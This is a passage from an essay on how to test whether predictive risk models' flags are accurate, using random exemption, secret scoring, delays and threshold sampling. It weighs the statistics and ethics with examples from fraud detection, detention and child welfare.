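| Outcome rate after a "no" | Outcome rate after a "yes" | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
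| 20% | 40% | 41 |
| 20% | 25% | 536 |
| 20% | 21% | 12,520 |

These numbers are optimistic. With N cases in each group, a real effect would typically only just reach the usual standard of statistical significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability".

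Their only real-world example comes from a Japanese fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Position seemed to affect whether shoppers clicked on men's items but not women's. The effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time. An item's position is also only loosely comparable to a prediction, so the example is more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for showing the danger.

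Because the test compares averages, it would show no effect if a prediction helped half the people and harmed the other half equally. It also measures whether predictions change outcomes, not whether a model's flags are correct. But someone running the test could also calculate each person's real score and keep it hidden. The people left alone would then include some with high scores and some with low ones, and their outcomes would give both the model's precision and its recall.

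### When the stakes are higher

Stripe's mistakes cost money, and a company can decide in advance how much to lose. If the invented agency ran the same test, exempting 5% of its 500 flagged people, it would release 25 of them by lottery.

| If the precision of the flags is | Expected offenders among the 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | Fewer than 1 |
| 5% | About 1 |
| 60% | 15 |

The agency can't use its files to distinguish these possibilities, but 25 releases would easily be enough to tell the last from the other two. They would not be enough to tell 0.2% from 5%, though finding no offenders among those released would suggest that precision was below about 11%.

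If the precision is 60%, the test would lead to 15 violent offences against people who never agreed to take part, which is a powerful reason to refuse it. But this objection assumes that the flags are mostly right, which is what the test is meant to check. If the precision is 5%, refusing the test keeps 19 harmless people in detention for every offence it prevents. The objection is stronger when there is independent evidence that the flags are accurate than when the only evidence comes from the agency's own files.

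The agency could reduce the danger by releasing people in stages, perhaps starting with five and stopping if two of them offend. If the precision were 5%, there would be only about a 2% chance of two or more offending among the first five, so that result would be good evidence that the precision was much higher. Some risk would remain, because even one offence could be a murder.

A lottery treats identical cases differently, and some people also object to it for that reason. But so does a court where the outcome depends on which judge is on duty, and a lottery doesn't favour defendants with better lawyers.

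Exemption raises different consent problems in each setting. A detained person would presumably welcome it, but nobody can ask the people they might harm for consent. In a coma ward, exemption would mean continuing life support, and it would be wrong to do that by lottery against a patient's known wishes. A hospital could instead ask relatives whether they were willing to wait.

The law sometimes rules out random exemptions. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate reports of child abuse, so Allegheny County could not exempt those families. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all when the effects of its predictions are too subtle to detect easily and testing would be unethical, unless some other method can detect them.

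### Substitutes for full exemption

An agency that won't release people at random from its whole list could randomly exempt only people just above the threshold. It is least sure about these people, and would have left them alone if the threshold had been slightly higher. Suppose it releases a random 30 of the 60 lowest-scoring people it flagged, and 6 of them offend. It can then estimate that about 12 of the 60 would have offended if all had been released, and use that estimate to decide whether to raise the threshold.

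The agency can infer little from this about the other 440. Without further assumptions, overall precision could be between about 2% and 90%. If the agency assumes that people with higher scores are at least as dangerous as those with lower scores, precision is at least 20%, but this presupposes that the score works at the top of its range.

The agency could also take a less severe action, such as supervising some flagged people at home instead of detaining them, and observe whether they offend. Supervision deters people, so an offence rate of 10% would suggest that the rate without supervision was at least that high, but not how much higher. Stripe lets businesses send payments of intermediate risk to human reviewers, which is less severe than blocking them. But if a reviewer rejects a payment, the company gets a second opinion without learning whether the payment was fraudulent.

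Delay can help when outcomes arrive quickly. Suppose the agency waited a month before detaining anyone, and offences were spread evenly over the year. It would see about 2 offences among the 500 people if 25 of them were going to offend, and about 25 offences if 300 were. A month would be enough to tell the two cases apart. Delay would work badly for a ten-year forecast, or for a threat so urgent that waiting a month defeats the purpose of acting.

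The least intrusive option is to calculate scores in secret before anyone acts on them. Colorado's trial did this for one group of families, and Amsterdam had staff check flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. If the invented agency had scored all 10,000 people and left them alone for a year, it would have known its exact precision and recall for that year. It would also have had to explain to victims' families why it had not acted on its list of dangerous people.

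Secret scoring works only if outcomes can be observed under existing decisions. A court that tests a new score in secret still won't learn how the defendants its judges already jail would have behaved if released. The results also become outdated. Stripe's test data were two months old when its first model went into service, and an agency that stops testing once it starts detaining people can't tell if its flags become less accurate.
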